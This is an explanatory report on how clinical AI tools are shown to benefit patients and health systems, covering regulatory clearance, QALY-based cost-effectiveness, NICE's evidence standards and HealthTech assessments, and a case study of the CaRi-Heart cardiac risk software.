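# How clinical AI tools are shown to benefit patients and health systems

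## What counts as benefit, and how it is measured

Clinical AI tools are programs that turn medical data, such as scans, blood results or recorded consultations, into something staff can act on, such as a mark on an image, a risk score, an alert or a draft of the doctor's notes. Most tools on sale read medical images. Developers usually build clinical AI tools by machine learning, fitting a program to many past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They tend to report a tool's performance as a measure of accuracy, for example the share of cancers it detects.

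Even when a tool is accurate, a regulator must decide whether a company may sell it, and clinicians and researchers must study whether patients do better when staff use it. Whoever pays for the care then judges whether the improvement is worth the money, given what else the money could buy. Health technology assessment (HTA) is the public process of making this last judgement. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out HTA, writes guidance for the National Health Service (NHS) and publishes its methods in full.

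### Permission to sell

Regulatory clearance is legal permission to sell a device, based on safety and performance for its stated purpose. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A low- or moderate-risk device with no such predecessor can take the De Novo route. Only the riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the FDA normally wants clinical studies. A company whose software flags suspicious scans can often make its case by comparing the software's output on stored scans with the judgement of expert readers.

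To get the CE mark that the European Union requires, a maker has to show that its device meets a list of safety and performance requirements and support this with a clinical evaluation. An independent body checks the work for all but the lowest-risk devices. EU rules include "clinical benefit" but define it to cover outcomes related to diagnosis, so a correct test result can count as a benefit in itself. Britain has its own UKCA mark and also accepts the CE mark. NICE's manual for devices, diagnostics and software (together "HealthTech") treats either mark as the usual regulatory approval a product needs (NICE, 2025). The British rules are changing. In October 2026 ministers accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare (National Health Executive, *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*, 2026), and they are bringing in monitoring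 of AI devices throughout their working life.

None of the three systems generally requires proof of better patient outcomes before a product can be sold. Regulators assess whether the product safely does what its maker claims. If a company claims only that its software marks suspected fractures on X-rays, a study of how accurately it does so is enough, and the company does not have to show that patients recover better. A company that claims longer survival has to support that claim, which gives companies some reason to claim less. Trials long enough to measure survival are also difficult in practice because the software version being tested may be replaced before the trial ends.

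### A ladder of evidence for tests

In 1991 two American researchers, Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury, published *The Efficacy of Diagnostic Imaging*, an article that sorts the evidence for a scan into six levels. The scheme works equally well for AI. Take a tool that flags suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays:

1. Technical quality: whether the image is good enough to work from and, for software, whether the program gives a usable result at all on the hospital's own machines.
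2. Accuracy: how often the result is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test picks up. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears.
3. Change in diagnosis: whether the doctor comes to a different view because of the flag.
4. Change in treatment: whether the patient then gets a different scan, operation or drug, or avoids one.
5. Patient outcome: whether patients live longer or feel better.
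6. Value to society: whether the gain justifies the cost.

A test is unlikely to succeed at a higher level if it fails at a lower one, but many tests succeed at the lower levels without producing any benefit at the higher ones. The tool may flag a tumour that the radiologist had already seen, or reveal something new about a patient who is too frail for surgery. Earlier treatment may make no difference because the cancer had already spread, or because it was growing too slowly to ever cause trouble. Benefit also depends on the rest of the care pathway, the sequence of steps from first symptom or test to treatment. An X-ray report that arrives three days sooner does little for someone whose CT appointment is still a month away.

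Most of the evidence is at the lower levels. According to NICE's manual for technology appraisals (2022, last updated in March 2026), the literature on diagnostics consists largely of validity studies, with limited data on final patient outcomes. Few trials follow patients from test to outcome, so assessors usually rely on linked evidence, which combines separate studies of accuracy, decisions and treatment effects in a model.

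Some studies measure only a surrogate outcome, which stands in for the outcomes that matter to patients because it is easier to measure. Time to a scan is an example. NICE grades the support for a surrogate at three levels. The weakest is biological plausibility, meaning a reason to think that the surrogate affects the final outcome. The next is a consistent association between the two in observational studies. The strongest is evidence from randomised trials that the technology changed the surrogate and produced a matching change in the final outcome. For HealthTech, NICE accepts the weakest level as grounds for using a surrogate in a model, and its committees decide how much the resulting uncertainty matters. That standard is easy to meet, since almost any patient could plausibly benefit from a faster scan.

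### Counting health in QALYs

A payer needs a common unit to compare a stroke tool with a hip replacement. NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year of life in full health or a longer time in poorer health. Each state of health has a utility, a number on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. QALYs are calculated by multiplying the utility of a state by the years a person spends in it, so four years at 0.75 make 3 QALYs. A treatment that raises someone's utility from 0.7 to 0.8 for two years yields 0.2 QALYs without extending their life.

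The utilities are based on patients' ratings of their own health on a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version offers three answers to each item, which makes 243 possible health states, and the newer one offers five, which makes 3,125. Members of the public value these states. For example, a person might be asked how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a particular state. Someone who answers six gives that state a utility of 0.6.

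NICE wants the values that convert questionnaire answers into QALYs to come from a representative sample of the UK population. Its manual still uses the values for the older version of the questionnaire, with a conversion for answers to the newer one. Slides for NICE's December board meeting (NICE, 2025) list a new value set among the coming changes. The same answers will then convert into a different number of QALYs, which could change some decisions near the cost-effectiveness threshold.

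The QALY calculation rests on assumptions that do not always match people's preferences. One is that people would give up the same share of their remaining life to escape a health state however long it lasts. Another is that the value of a health state does not depend on what comes before or after it. Anyone who thinks these assumptions fail in a particular case can submit evidence to NICE. NICE counts health effects on patients and, where relevant, carers. It counts only costs to the NHS and publicly funded social care, so its standard analysis does not include the benefit of a patient returning to work sooner.

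### Cost per QALY, and the range now in force

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of a technology divided by the extra QALYs, compared with the care patients would otherwise get:

ICER = (cost with the tool − cost without it) ÷ (QALYs with the tool − QALYs without it)

The payer compares this with a cost-effectiveness threshold, the most it will normally spend to gain one QALY. The NHS has a fixed budget, so when it adopts a more expensive technology it has less to spend on other services, and patients who rely on them lose health. Ideally, the threshold would equal the cost per QALY of the care that the new spending displaces. NICE acknowledges that it lacks the information to calculate this figure precisely, so it uses a range.

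For technology appraisals, the cost-effectiveness range is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. Below £25,000, a committee normally decides on the estimate, and must justify a refusal by citing doubts about the model or its inputs. Between the two figures, it also weighs how certain the estimate is, whether it leaves out real benefits, and how the technology affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the committee needs a stronger case the higher the estimate.

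NICE's core threshold range was £20,000 to £30,000 until the spring of 2026. In April, NICE (2026) announced that the higher range had taken effect after a government decision, and forecast that the change would allow it to recommend three to five more medicines a year, in addition to the current 70 or so. No earlier government had changed the core threshold since NICE began 26 years before.

Ministers can now set the threshold, but the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) limits this power to technology appraisals and a separate programme for very rare diseases. The new range applies to devices that go through a technology appraisal, but AI tools usually go through the HealthTech programme, whose manual still uses £20,000 and £30,000. After the April change, NICE confirmed on a question-and-answer page that it was waiting for the government to say whether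 the new range would apply to its other guidance. For now, NICE values a QALY from software assessed through the HealthTech programme at £5,000 less than the same QALY from a drug.

It is hard to find a principle behind the difference. The NICE board slides record a proposal to use the new range in all NICE guidance, and economists at the Office of Health Economics, a London research institute, argue for the same in *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*. In the public consultation, however, 53% of 203 respondents opposed letting ministers set the figure for all guidance, although many of them objected to ministers having the power at all. Among those answering for a business, 89% were in favour. Some respondents also feared a net loss of health across the population. The worry makes sense on NICE's own reasoning, because a higher threshold brings no new money, so funding more treatments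 displaces care that other patients were getting.

A ratio can mislead. A tool that saves money and improves health has a negative ICER, and so does a tool that costs more and does harm. Health economists therefore often prefer the net monetary benefit:

Net monetary benefit = (threshold × QALYs gained) − extra cost

A tool is worth paying for if its net monetary benefit, the money value of the health it adds minus its extra cost, is above zero. NICE asks companies to express this in health instead, as the QALYs gained minus the QALYs that the extra money would have bought elsewhere, calculated at both £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. It finds this especially useful when the differences between options are small, and when a technology gives slightly less health for less money. Both are likely with AI, which might do a specialist's job nearly as well and far more cheaply.

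### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a hospital scans 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease. Its doctors find 80 of them. With an AI tool that costs £30 a patient, they find 90. Missed cases fall from 20 to 10, so a seller would say that the tool halves them.

Five of the ten extra patients would soon have come back with symptoms and been diagnosed anyway, with no loss of health from the delay. The other five gain 0.2 QALY each from earlier treatment, or 1 QALY in total. The tool costs £30,000 for the 1,000 patients, so the ICER is £30,000 per QALY. Counting a gain for all ten patients would have given £15,000 per QALY.

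The tool also raises 20 extra false alarms among the 900 healthy patients. Each leads to further tests costing £500, or £10,000 in total. This brings the extra cost to £40,000 and the ICER to £40,000 per QALY.

| Threshold per QALY | Net monetary benefit, price of the tool only | Net monetary benefit, false alarms included |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | −£10,000 | −£20,000 |
| £25,000 | −£5,000 | −£15,000 |
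| £30,000 | £0 | −£10,000 |
| £35,000 | £5,000 | −£5,000 |

Once the false alarms are counted, the tool fails at every threshold in the table, though it could pass at a lower price. At £30,000 per QALY, the health gain is worth £30,000. Subtracting the £10,000 cost of the false alarms leaves £20 a patient for the software. At £20,000 per QALY, only £10 a patient is left. NICE calls this kind of figure a switching value, meaning the value of an input at which the decision would change, and recommends calculating it for software that its makers will soon replace with a newer version. A full model would also include the cost of treating the five patients earlier, any later treatment they avoid, and the worry caused to 20 healthy people.

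Budget impact is the total yearly cost to the payer of adopting the tool, whatever its value for money. The invented tool costs £40,000 for 1,000 patients, including follow-up tests. At two million scans a year it costs £80 million, with the same ICER. Budget impact includes value added tax, which NICE leaves out of the cost-per-QALY analysis. If a medicine looks likely to cost the NHS more than £40 million in any of its first three financial years, NHS England offers to negotiate with the company and can ask for more time to introduce it. The NICE manual sets no such threshold for HealthTech, but NICE may assess the effect on spending and staffing alongside its guidance, and its committees may want stronger evidence for a tool that would use a lot of resources.

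### Comparator, time horizon and released capacity

The comparator is the care patients would get without the tool, and changing it can reverse the result. In a hospital whose doctors already find 88 of the 100 cases, a tool that brings them to 90 adds two. If one of those would soon have been found anyway, £30,000 buys a single gain of 0.2 QALY, or £150,000 per QALY before counting any false alarms. Another hospital might already reach 90 by paying a second doctor £40 a patient to read every scan. If the software can take over the second reading with no loss of accuracy, that hospital saves £10,000 per 1,000 patients and their health stays the same. NICE tells assessors to use established NHS practice as the comparator, which can mean no activity at all, and to describe its delays and variations accurately. But practice differs between hospitals, and a company has good reason to prefer a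 comparison with the weaker ones.

The time horizon is the period over which the analysis counts costs and health. Suppose that each of the five patients who benefit has gained only 0.02 QALY by the end of the first year. An analysis that stops there gives a total gain of 0.1 QALY and an ICER of £300,000, whereas a lifetime analysis gives £30,000. NICE generally wants a lifetime horizon when technologies differ in their effect on survival. Nobody has observed most of that lifetime, so the result depends on the modeller's assumptions, and NICE asks for several scenarios, including one in which the benefit stops when use of the technology stops. NICE also discounts future costs and health by 3.5% a year. A QALY gained ten years from now counts as about 0.71 of a QALY today, so if the whole gain in the example came then, the cost per QALY would rise from £30,000 to about £42,000. A longer horizon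 can also add costs, because the NHS goes on treating the same disease during any years of life the tool adds.

Released capacity means staff time or appointments that a tool frees. If the tool in the example also saves six minutes of a doctor's time per patient, it frees 100 hours over the 1,000 patients, worth £12,000 at £120 an hour. Subtracting that £12,000 lowers the cost per QALY from £40,000 to £28,000, which is inside the HealthTech range. If the hospital puts only half of those hours to use, the cost per QALY is £34,000, which is outside the range. Rachael MacDonald, a health economist, does a similar calculation in York Health Economics Consortium's *Does saving healthcare professionals’ time really save money?*, published in October 2026. Her imaginary technology costs £25,000 a year and frees 1,500 nursing hours, worth £75,000 at £50 an hour. It saves £50,000 if nurses use every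 freed hour productively, loses £25,000 if they use none, and breaks even at about a third. She warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be so tidy, and that the size of each saving matters as much as the total. Saving each nurse two minutes a day will rarely let anyone see another patient, although she thinks it may help nurses' wellbeing.

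## What NICE asks of AI and digital tools

NICE has written two sets of rules that apply to AI. Its evidence standards framework describes the evidence a digital product should have, and any company or NHS buyer can use it without involving NICE. Its HealthTech manual governs the assessments NICE carries out itself, which end in published guidance on whether the NHS should use a product.

### The evidence standards framework

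NHS England, which runs the health service, commissioned the framework in 2018. Developers were bringing apps and software to market with little evidence that they worked, and many people in the field regarded published trials as too slow for products with such short development cycles. NHS England wanted standards that local buyers could use without expertise in health economics, medicine or computing. *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies* (Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team first searched for existing schemes and shortlisted eight, none of which defined the evidence a product must have. NICE therefore drafted its own standards and revised them through 13 workshops with more than 150 people from 95 organisations. It published a trial version in December 2018 and the full version in March 2019.

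NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) originally covered software with fixed algorithms, including those that developers update from time to time, but not AI that keeps learning while in use. The August 2022 version includes requirements for AI and for algorithms that change over time. It also follows an international scheme for classifying medical software by risk, which the 2018 team had rejected because it had too few categories.

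The framework is voluntary. NICE's *Digital health* page was still directing developers and buyers to it in May 2026. A product may also have to meet an NHS checklist, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, before a hospital can use it. HTN's *Digital technology assessment criteria refreshed to create simpler more trusted pathway* (2026) reports that NHS England simplified the checklist in February 2026 and confirmed that it would align more closely with NICE. The checklist covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, usability and data exchange with other systems, so a product can pass without evidence that patients do better.

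NICE sorts products into three tiers by what they do and how much harm they could cause, and divides the highest tier into four groups:

| Tier and group | What the product does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Saves money or staff time, with no effect that anyone could measure in individual patients | Electronic prescribing that gives no advice about individual patients |
| B | Lets people exchange messages, keep a health diary or read general advice | A symptom diary that stays on the patient's phone |
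| C: inform | Supplies information for staff to review later | Stored blood pressure readings |
| C: drive | Helps staff to diagnose, choose treatment or decide who goes first | A score for the risk of developing a disease |
| C: diagnose | Detects a disease so that staff can act at once or soon after | Analysis of scans to guide treatment in acute stroke |
| C: treat | Delivers therapy | An app that hears breathing stop during sleep and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper |

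A product's tier depends on its intended purpose, whatever technology it uses. Software that allocates non-clinical staff belongs in tier A, but software that uses patients' symptoms to decide who is seen first belongs in tier C. Almost all AI that reads medical images is therefore in tier C. NICE defines intended purpose to include how people are likely to use the product in practice, which makes it harder for a company to reach a lower tier by describing its product modestly.

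### What a diagnostic AI tool has to show

The framework contains 21 standards in five groups. Nine of the standards concern design. For AI, the company should list the data it used to train and test the tool, explain how it labelled the data, and show how closely the people in the data resemble the patients the tool is meant for. It should describe what it did to prevent bias against particular groups. It also has to say how closely professionals will supervise the tool, which could mean checking every result, reviewing trends at intervals or tracking how often staff overrule it.

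Four standards cover how the company describes the tool's value. The company maps the care pathway with and without the tool, then estimates the difference in health, costs and resources. Two standards on delivering value require a budget impact analysis from every company and a cost-effectiveness analysis where the cost is large for the buyer. Buyers differ in what they count as large, so the same tool might need a cost-effectiveness analysis for a national contract but not for a single hospital's. Three deployment standards cover the data and equipment the tool needs, staff training, and whether the company's servers can handle the expected demand.

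The remaining three standards concern performance. Standard 14, on effectiveness, is the only one of the 21 that applies to tier C alone. For a tool that diagnoses, NICE asks for at least one high-quality study of the product itself. The study can measure either the tool's accuracy against a reference standard (the best available way of establishing who has the disease) or its agreement with current practice. Agreement is a weak test for a product sold as an improvement on current practice, because software that repeated every mistake the radiologists made would agree with them perfectly.

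NICE recognises that accuracy alone "does not demonstrate clinical utility" and says that companies may need to add linked evidence, which can come from studies of other technologies. Tools in the "treat" group face a stricter rule and need at least one study that introduces the tool and shows better outcomes, preferably a randomised trial. The difference makes sense if earlier trials have already shown that treating the disease works, but less so if the extra patients found by AI have smaller or milder disease than the patients in those trials, since they may gain less from the same treatment.

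Standard 15 covers evidence from practice. The company should show that a UK pilot went well, for example with a statement from the pilot site. For AI, NICE also suggests running the tool in "silent mode", in which the software analyses data from a hospital's own patients but staff do not use the results. The hospital can then see whether the tool performs as well on its scanners and patients as it did in the company's study. Standard 16 requires a plan for tracking use and performance after purchase.

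Companies with young products often cannot meet all these standards, so in 2022 NICE identified 16 of them as suitable for tools entering a programme that gathers evidence during use. These early deployment standards include all those on design and on describing value, but leave out those on effectiveness, evidence from practice, budget impact, cost-effectiveness and the capacity to scale up. The tool must already be a finished product with any regulatory clearance it needs. At this stage a buyer has the company's account of the expected benefit and a plan for collecting data, but not necessarily evidence that the benefit exists.

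### The HealthTech programme

NICE's own assessments follow the HealthTech manual, published in July 2025 after NICE merged its separate programmes for diagnostics, medical devices and procedures. Most assessments compare several products that do the same job, but some cover a single product, such as CaRi-Heart, software that predicts heart risk from CT scans.

NICE chooses the route for each topic. The early-use route is for products that could meet a serious need but have limited evidence and little or no use in the NHS. The routine-use route is for products with more evidence, including those that have finished a period of early use. In a further route, NICE compares products that the NHS already uses widely, mainly to help buyers choose between them.

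Each assessment begins with a scope, which defines the patients, comparator and outcomes. Scoping takes about ten weeks, and the evidence review takes another 12 to 30. For a large or complicated topic, NICE commissions an external assessment group, a team independent of the companies, to review the studies and build an economic model. For simpler topics, NICE's own staff may do the work. Companies answer NICE's requests for information rather than write their own submission, as drug makers do in a technology appraisal. They can also supply an economic model, and they have ten working days to point out factual errors in the external group's report.

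A committee then discusses the report with clinicians, patients and other experts, and makes its decision after they leave. NICE publishes draft guidance, and anyone may comment within 15 working days. NICE lets companies and other stakeholders challenge the final draft only for a factual error or a breach of its process, not for how much weight the committee gave a study.

There are four possible verdicts in a routine-use assessment:

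| Verdict | Reason | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Can be used | Enough evidence of benefit and value for money | The NHS, from its core budget |
| Can be used during the evidence generation period | Promising, but with important gaps in the evidence | The NHS pays for the tool from its core budget, and the company arranges funding for the studies |
| More research is needed | Too little evidence to justify NHS funding | The company, a research grant or other money from outside the core budget |
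| Should not be used | No benefit or poor value, and further evidence is unlikely to change this | The NHS should not buy it |

The second verdict is exceptional in routine-use assessments but is the purpose of the early-use route. An early-use committee decides whether the tool has "plausible potential" to meet the need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the risks in the meantime. Reviewers can take shortcuts with the literature search and make bigger assumptions in the model than they would for routine use. In October 2026, for example, NICE allowed temporary use of five tools that help find prostate cancer on MRI scans, as pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* reported.

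NICE publishes an evidence generation plan alongside a conditional recommendation, listing the data it needs for a later decision. Companies normally have three years to collect the data. NICE checks progress after six months, after a year and then annually, and it can withdraw the recommendation if a company stops cooperating or the planned studies will not resolve the main uncertainties. It also advises hospitals to bear in mind when negotiating contract length that the recommendation may change.

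### Whether any AI tool has a funding mandate

Local buyers decide whether to buy a HealthTech product, even after NICE's most favourable verdict. When a technology appraisal recommends a medicine, the NHS in England must normally fund it within three months, but a NICE board paper describes HealthTech guidance as having "no associated funding requirement". In Digital Health's *NICE welcomes the equal treatment of health tech with medicines*, Sam Roberts, then NICE's chief executive, said that until then only medicines had had a clear route to funding after a recommendation.

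The government's ten-year plan for the NHS promised to extend that route to some devices and software. NICE announced the resulting National HealthTech Access Programme in February 2026 (Digital Health, *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme*, 2026). The programme puts a small number of products through technology appraisal, and NICE says the NHS will pay for those it recommends across the whole service, as it does for medicines. The first two topics are AI that examines images of tissue samples for prostate and breast cancer, and a swallowed sponge that collects cells from the gullet. Ministers have also referred AI for chest X-rays in suspected lung cancer, subject to further evidence.

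NICE proposes topics for the programme, and ministers decide which ones enter. A NICE board paper from March 2026 suggested choosing topics by their likely cost impact, their evidence and how far they would transform services. Most AI tools are unlikely to qualify soon, because the programme has few places and most tools have little evidence. Tools that do qualify benefit both from the mandate and from being judged against NICE's higher cost-effectiveness range.

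No AI tool had received a mandate in this way by spring 2026. Every published item then on NICE's list of AI topics was either HealthTech guidance or an advice briefing. The two appraisals of tissue-image software, one for each cancer, were in development and had no publication date. NICE's manual allows a tool that has completed its early-use period to go through a technology appraisal, so a conditional verdict could eventually lead to a mandate.

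### NICE's record so far

In November 2026, NICE staff presented a review of the agency's HealthTech guidance from 2010 to 2026 at a conference in Vienna. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, by Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, counts 236 digital technologies in 33 evaluations, including smartphone apps and web platforms as well as AI. Nine of the evaluations concerned mental health and seven concerned cancer. Twenty-eight of the evaluations went through the early-use route.

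Of the 27 evaluations that NICE had published, 23 (85%) allowed access to at least some of the products. This percentage is a poor measure of how many products have been shown to be worthwhile, because it combines conditional with routine access and counts a topic as a success even if the committee accepted only some of the products. NICE also selects topics partly for their promise, so unpromising products may never reach a committee.

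The most common essential evidence gap was in data on effectiveness, which affected 15 of the 27 topics. Either nobody had compared the product properly with standard care or the studies were too short. This is to be expected, because most products go through a route designed for those without such data. Whether companies fill the gaps within three years matters more for patients than the share of topics approved.

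### Software that changes after the assessment

Unlike a drug, an AI tool can change several times while evidence on it is still being gathered. Bahadori, Buckle and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Digital Health Technologies*, argue that NICE's framework is too static for such products. They give the example of KardiaMobile, a portable heart monitor with AI software. They say it was hard to fit the device into conventional trials and to produce economic evidence that NICE would accept. They want the framework to change as evidence arrives, with an initial review on preliminary data followed by continuous reassessment. They also propose "sandboxes", controlled real-world settings in which companies could test and refine their products, as British financial firms already can.

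Their article is an opinion piece with no new data, and part of its criticism is mistaken. They say the framework relies on clinical trials and is weak on real-world evidence, but a diagnostic tool can meet standard 14 without a trial, and standards 15 and 16 are about performance in practice. The early-use route also resembles the staged review they propose, although it normally leads to a single reassessment after three years rather than continuous review.

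Under standard 16 of NICE's framework, the company and the buyer agree how often the software will be updated, what data the company will retrain it on, how they will detect a fall in performance, including in particular groups of patients, and who must be told. A tool needs a new evaluation if an added function changes its purpose and classification. Enforcement is weak because the framework is voluntary, and a hospital may not have the staff to check whether an updated version is as good as the previous one.

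In its own assessments, NICE can consider studies of an earlier version of a tool, particularly when there is little evidence on the current one, and the committee judges how far their results still apply. NICE may also state in its guidance the level of performance that a tool must maintain to remain cost-effective. Leaving false alarms aside, the invented tool in the worked example costs £30,000 per QALY, the top of the HealthTech range, when it finds ten extra cases per 1,000 patients. If an update reduced the extra cases to eight and half of those patients still benefited, the cost would rise to £37,500 per QALY. NICE could therefore tell hospitals to keep using the tool only while it finds at least ten extra cases per 1,000 patients. Such a condition is optional under the manual, and it would work only if hospitals kept measuring how many extra cases the tool finds.

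Assessors also need to know which version a study tested. NICE expects companies to describe unpublished studies in line with recognised reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a study report should contain. A trial with a poorly chosen comparator can still comply in full, because the guidelines improve only the report. Several guidelines deal with AI. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials, including the version of the algorithm, how poor-quality data were handled, how the output contributed to decisions and any analysis of errors. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for the small, early studies in which clinicians first use a tool on real patients. Its 17 AI-specific items include safety, how staff work with the tool and any changes to it during the study. CHEERS-AI (2024), which researchers at NICE helped to write, extends the general checklist for economic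 evaluations to AI, so that readers can see what an economic model assumes about the tool, including whether the tool's performance changes over time.

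## Heart CT analysis: benefit predicted by a model

CaRi-Heart is software that estimates a patient's risk of dying from heart disease from a heart CT scan the patient has already had. In March 2023 NICE restricted it to research. On 2 December 2026 NICE recommended it for NHS patients who have a heart CT scan because of chest pain. Between these decisions, researchers tested its predictions on British patients, asked doctors how its reports changed their treatment plans, and built a model that predicts fewer heart attacks and deaths when it is used. By November 2025, no study had measured whether patients who get a CaRi-Heart report have fewer heart attacks or live longer.

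### What the software adds to a scan

About 300,000 people a year in England have a CT coronary angiogram, a scan that uses injected dye to show the arteries supplying the heart. Doctors use it mainly to look for obstructive disease, a narrowing severe enough to restrict blood flow. About 81% of patients in a large UK cohort had no obstructive disease, according to the scope for NICE's latest assessment, *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease* (2026). Hospitals usually reassure these patients and send them back to their GP.

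Some people without obstructive disease later have heart attacks. In ORFAN, an Oxford-led study of 40,091 patients, only a third of the major cardiac events occurred in people with obstructive disease, according to the article *Cardiac CT in the Era of Precision Cardiology*. Those people were roughly twice as likely to have an event as the others, but they made up only about a fifth of the cohort.

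A fatty deposit in an artery wall can become inflamed and rupture without having narrowed the artery much. Standard scan reports do not measure inflammation. The CaRi-Heart software estimates it from the X-ray density of the fat around the three main coronary arteries, which changes when the artery is inflamed. The hospital sends the scan to Caristo Diagnostics, the University of Oxford spin-out that makes the software, and trained operators there return a report within 48 hours. The report gives an inflammation score for each artery, as a percentile for the patient's age and sex. It also gives the patient's risk of cardiac death over the next eight years, which the software calculates from the inflammation, the deposits visible on the scan, and risk factors such as smoking, diabetes and cholesterol.

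The software then puts the patient in one of three categories. A risk of death below 5% normally counts as low or medium, 5% to 10% as high, and 10% or more as very high, but a high inflammation score can move a patient up. Under the rules in *Cost-effectiveness of a novel AI technology to quantify coronary inflammation* (Tsiachristas, Chan and colleagues, 2024), a score above the 90th percentile in either of two arteries puts a patient in the very high category whatever their predicted risk. Because the percentile compares people of the same age and sex, a 45-year-old with a small chance of dying can be in the same category as a 75-year-old with a large one.

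### From research only to recommended

NICE's 2023 guidance, *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease*, was an early value assessment, the forerunner of the early-use route. The committee accepted that the software probably improved predictions of cardiac death. It did not know what treatment doctors would offer based on a result, or whether patients would benefit. NICE was also worried about the cost of using the software widely while researchers collected evidence. Caristo had not set an NHS price, and private patients were paying £495 a scan.

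The committee asked for research on how well the software predicts risk in British patients, how it affects doctors' decisions, what happens to patients, and what it costs the NHS. In November 2025, NICE reviewed the new evidence on each question and concluded that it could change the recommendation (*Review decision*, 2025). It then opened an assessment for routine use and appointed Coreva Scientific as the external assessment group. It scheduled committee meetings for August and October 2026, with a public consultation on the draft guidance between them. In July the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised the software through the De Novo route (HCPLive, 2026).

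The final guidance allows the NHS to offer CaRi-Heart to everyone who has a heart CT scan after chest pain, according to NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*. The centre helped fund the research behind the product, so its account is not neutral. The recommendation almost certainly rests on linked evidence, because no outcome study existed a year earlier and a study of heart attacks and deaths takes much longer than a year. In effect, the committee accepted a chain of inference from prediction to survival. It is still uncertain how much of the predicted benefit is lost at each step.

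### Prediction

In 2023 the evidence on prediction came from one study, which included 3,912 German patients. The software predicted cardiac deaths better than a model based on ordinary risk factors, but British doctors do not use that model. They look at the scan alongside the patient's history, and if the scan is clear they may use QRISK3, a score that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The external assessors also suspected that the developers had already used the German data in earlier work on the algorithm, which would mean the study was not an independent test. Caristo replied that it had only ever used the data for validation. The published reports did not contain enough detail to settle the matter, according to the committee discussion that NICE published for consultation.

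ORFAN has since addressed much of this. Its researchers followed 3,393 consecutive British patients for a median of 7.7 years and recorded 706 major cardiac events (heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and cardiac deaths). The software's risk estimates predicted these events in the whole group and in people without obstructive disease. Adding the estimates to QRISK3 and to a standard grading of the scan improved the prediction, the comparison the 2023 committee had wanted.

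In late 2025, the software appeared to overestimate risk in people with obstructive disease, which might lead doctors to overtreat some of them. Caristo had given NICE results for different demographic and socioeconomic groups, but these were confidential, so outside researchers could not check whether the software works equally well for women and for people from ethnic minorities. Prediction is still the best-supported part of the case for the software, but it helps patients only if doctors act differently because of it.

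### Decisions

To find out whether doctors would, the researchers surveyed the care of 744 patients at four NHS trusts in 2021 and 2022. The local team first recorded a treatment plan based on the scan, the patient's history and QRISK3. The same team then received the CaRi-Heart report and recorded what it would change. The team changed the plan for 45% of patients, always by adding treatment: 24% would start a cholesterol-lowering statin, 13% would take a higher dose, and 8% would get some other treatment.

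The survey had no comparison group. Doctors asked to review a case again with a new report might revise some plans even if the report contained nothing useful, and the doctors in the survey knew that the researchers were interested in changes. A stronger design would have randomly assigned patients to have their case reviewed with or without the report. The survey also recorded what doctors planned to prescribe, which is more than patients take.

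A second study of 1,214 patients compared the software with a hypothetical doctor who follows NICE's guideline on preventing heart disease exactly. The software's categories would lead to new or stronger treatment, beyond what the guideline recommends, for 39% of patients. This answers the objection that CaRi-Heart only makes up for careless prescribing. It does not show that the extra treatment is worthwhile, since any tool that recommends statins more freely than the guideline would produce a similar figure.

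More recent figures come from a pilot that NHS England is funding in five trusts. About half of its 1,600 or more participants started a statin or moved to a higher dose after CaRi-Heart reclassified their risk, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre. The pilot is better evidence than the survey in that it counts prescriptions. But it has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these patients would have had the same treatment change anyway.

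### Treatment effect

No trial has tested treatment guided by CaRi-Heart, so Tsiachristas and colleagues took the effect of statins from a meta-analysis of 26 randomised trials with 170,000 participants. There is little doubt that statins work, but it is unclear how much they would benefit the patients this software picks out. The meta-analysis grouped people by conventional measures of risk, and NICE noted that the effect might differ in people grouped by CaRi-Heart's categories.

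Most of the modelled benefit should come from people who start a statin. The researchers assumed that patients began with 3.7 millimoles of harmful LDL cholesterol per litre of blood. Starting 40 mg of atorvastatin lowers that by 48%, or about 1.8 millimoles. Doubling the dose to 80 mg lowers it by 53%, only about 0.2 millimoles more. With 24% of patients starting a statin and 13% increasing the dose, the new users account for about 95% of the extra cholesterol reduction. The software's estimated value therefore depends on how many of these new users would not have started a statin without it.

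That number has probably fallen since the survey. In December 2023 NICE changed its guideline so that doctors should not rule out a statin just because a patient's ten-year QRISK3 score is below 10%, if the patient wants one or there is concern that the score is too low. Someone with chest pain and fatty deposits on a scan is an obvious candidate for a statin under this change. GPs in England prescribed a recommended statin or ezetimibe, a similar drug, to about 5.3 million people in 2023–24, almost 900,000 more than the year before. The new guideline applied for only the last few months of that year, so it cannot explain the whole rise. More patients now reach the scanner already taking a statin, and CaRi-Heart can do less for them, which NICE expected in the 2025 review to raise the software's cost per QALY.

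The pilot is some evidence that the benefit has not collapsed, because it was still running in 2026 and half of its patients had nevertheless started or increased a statin. Doctors could provide direct evidence by recording what they would prescribe for each patient under the current guideline before opening that patient's report.

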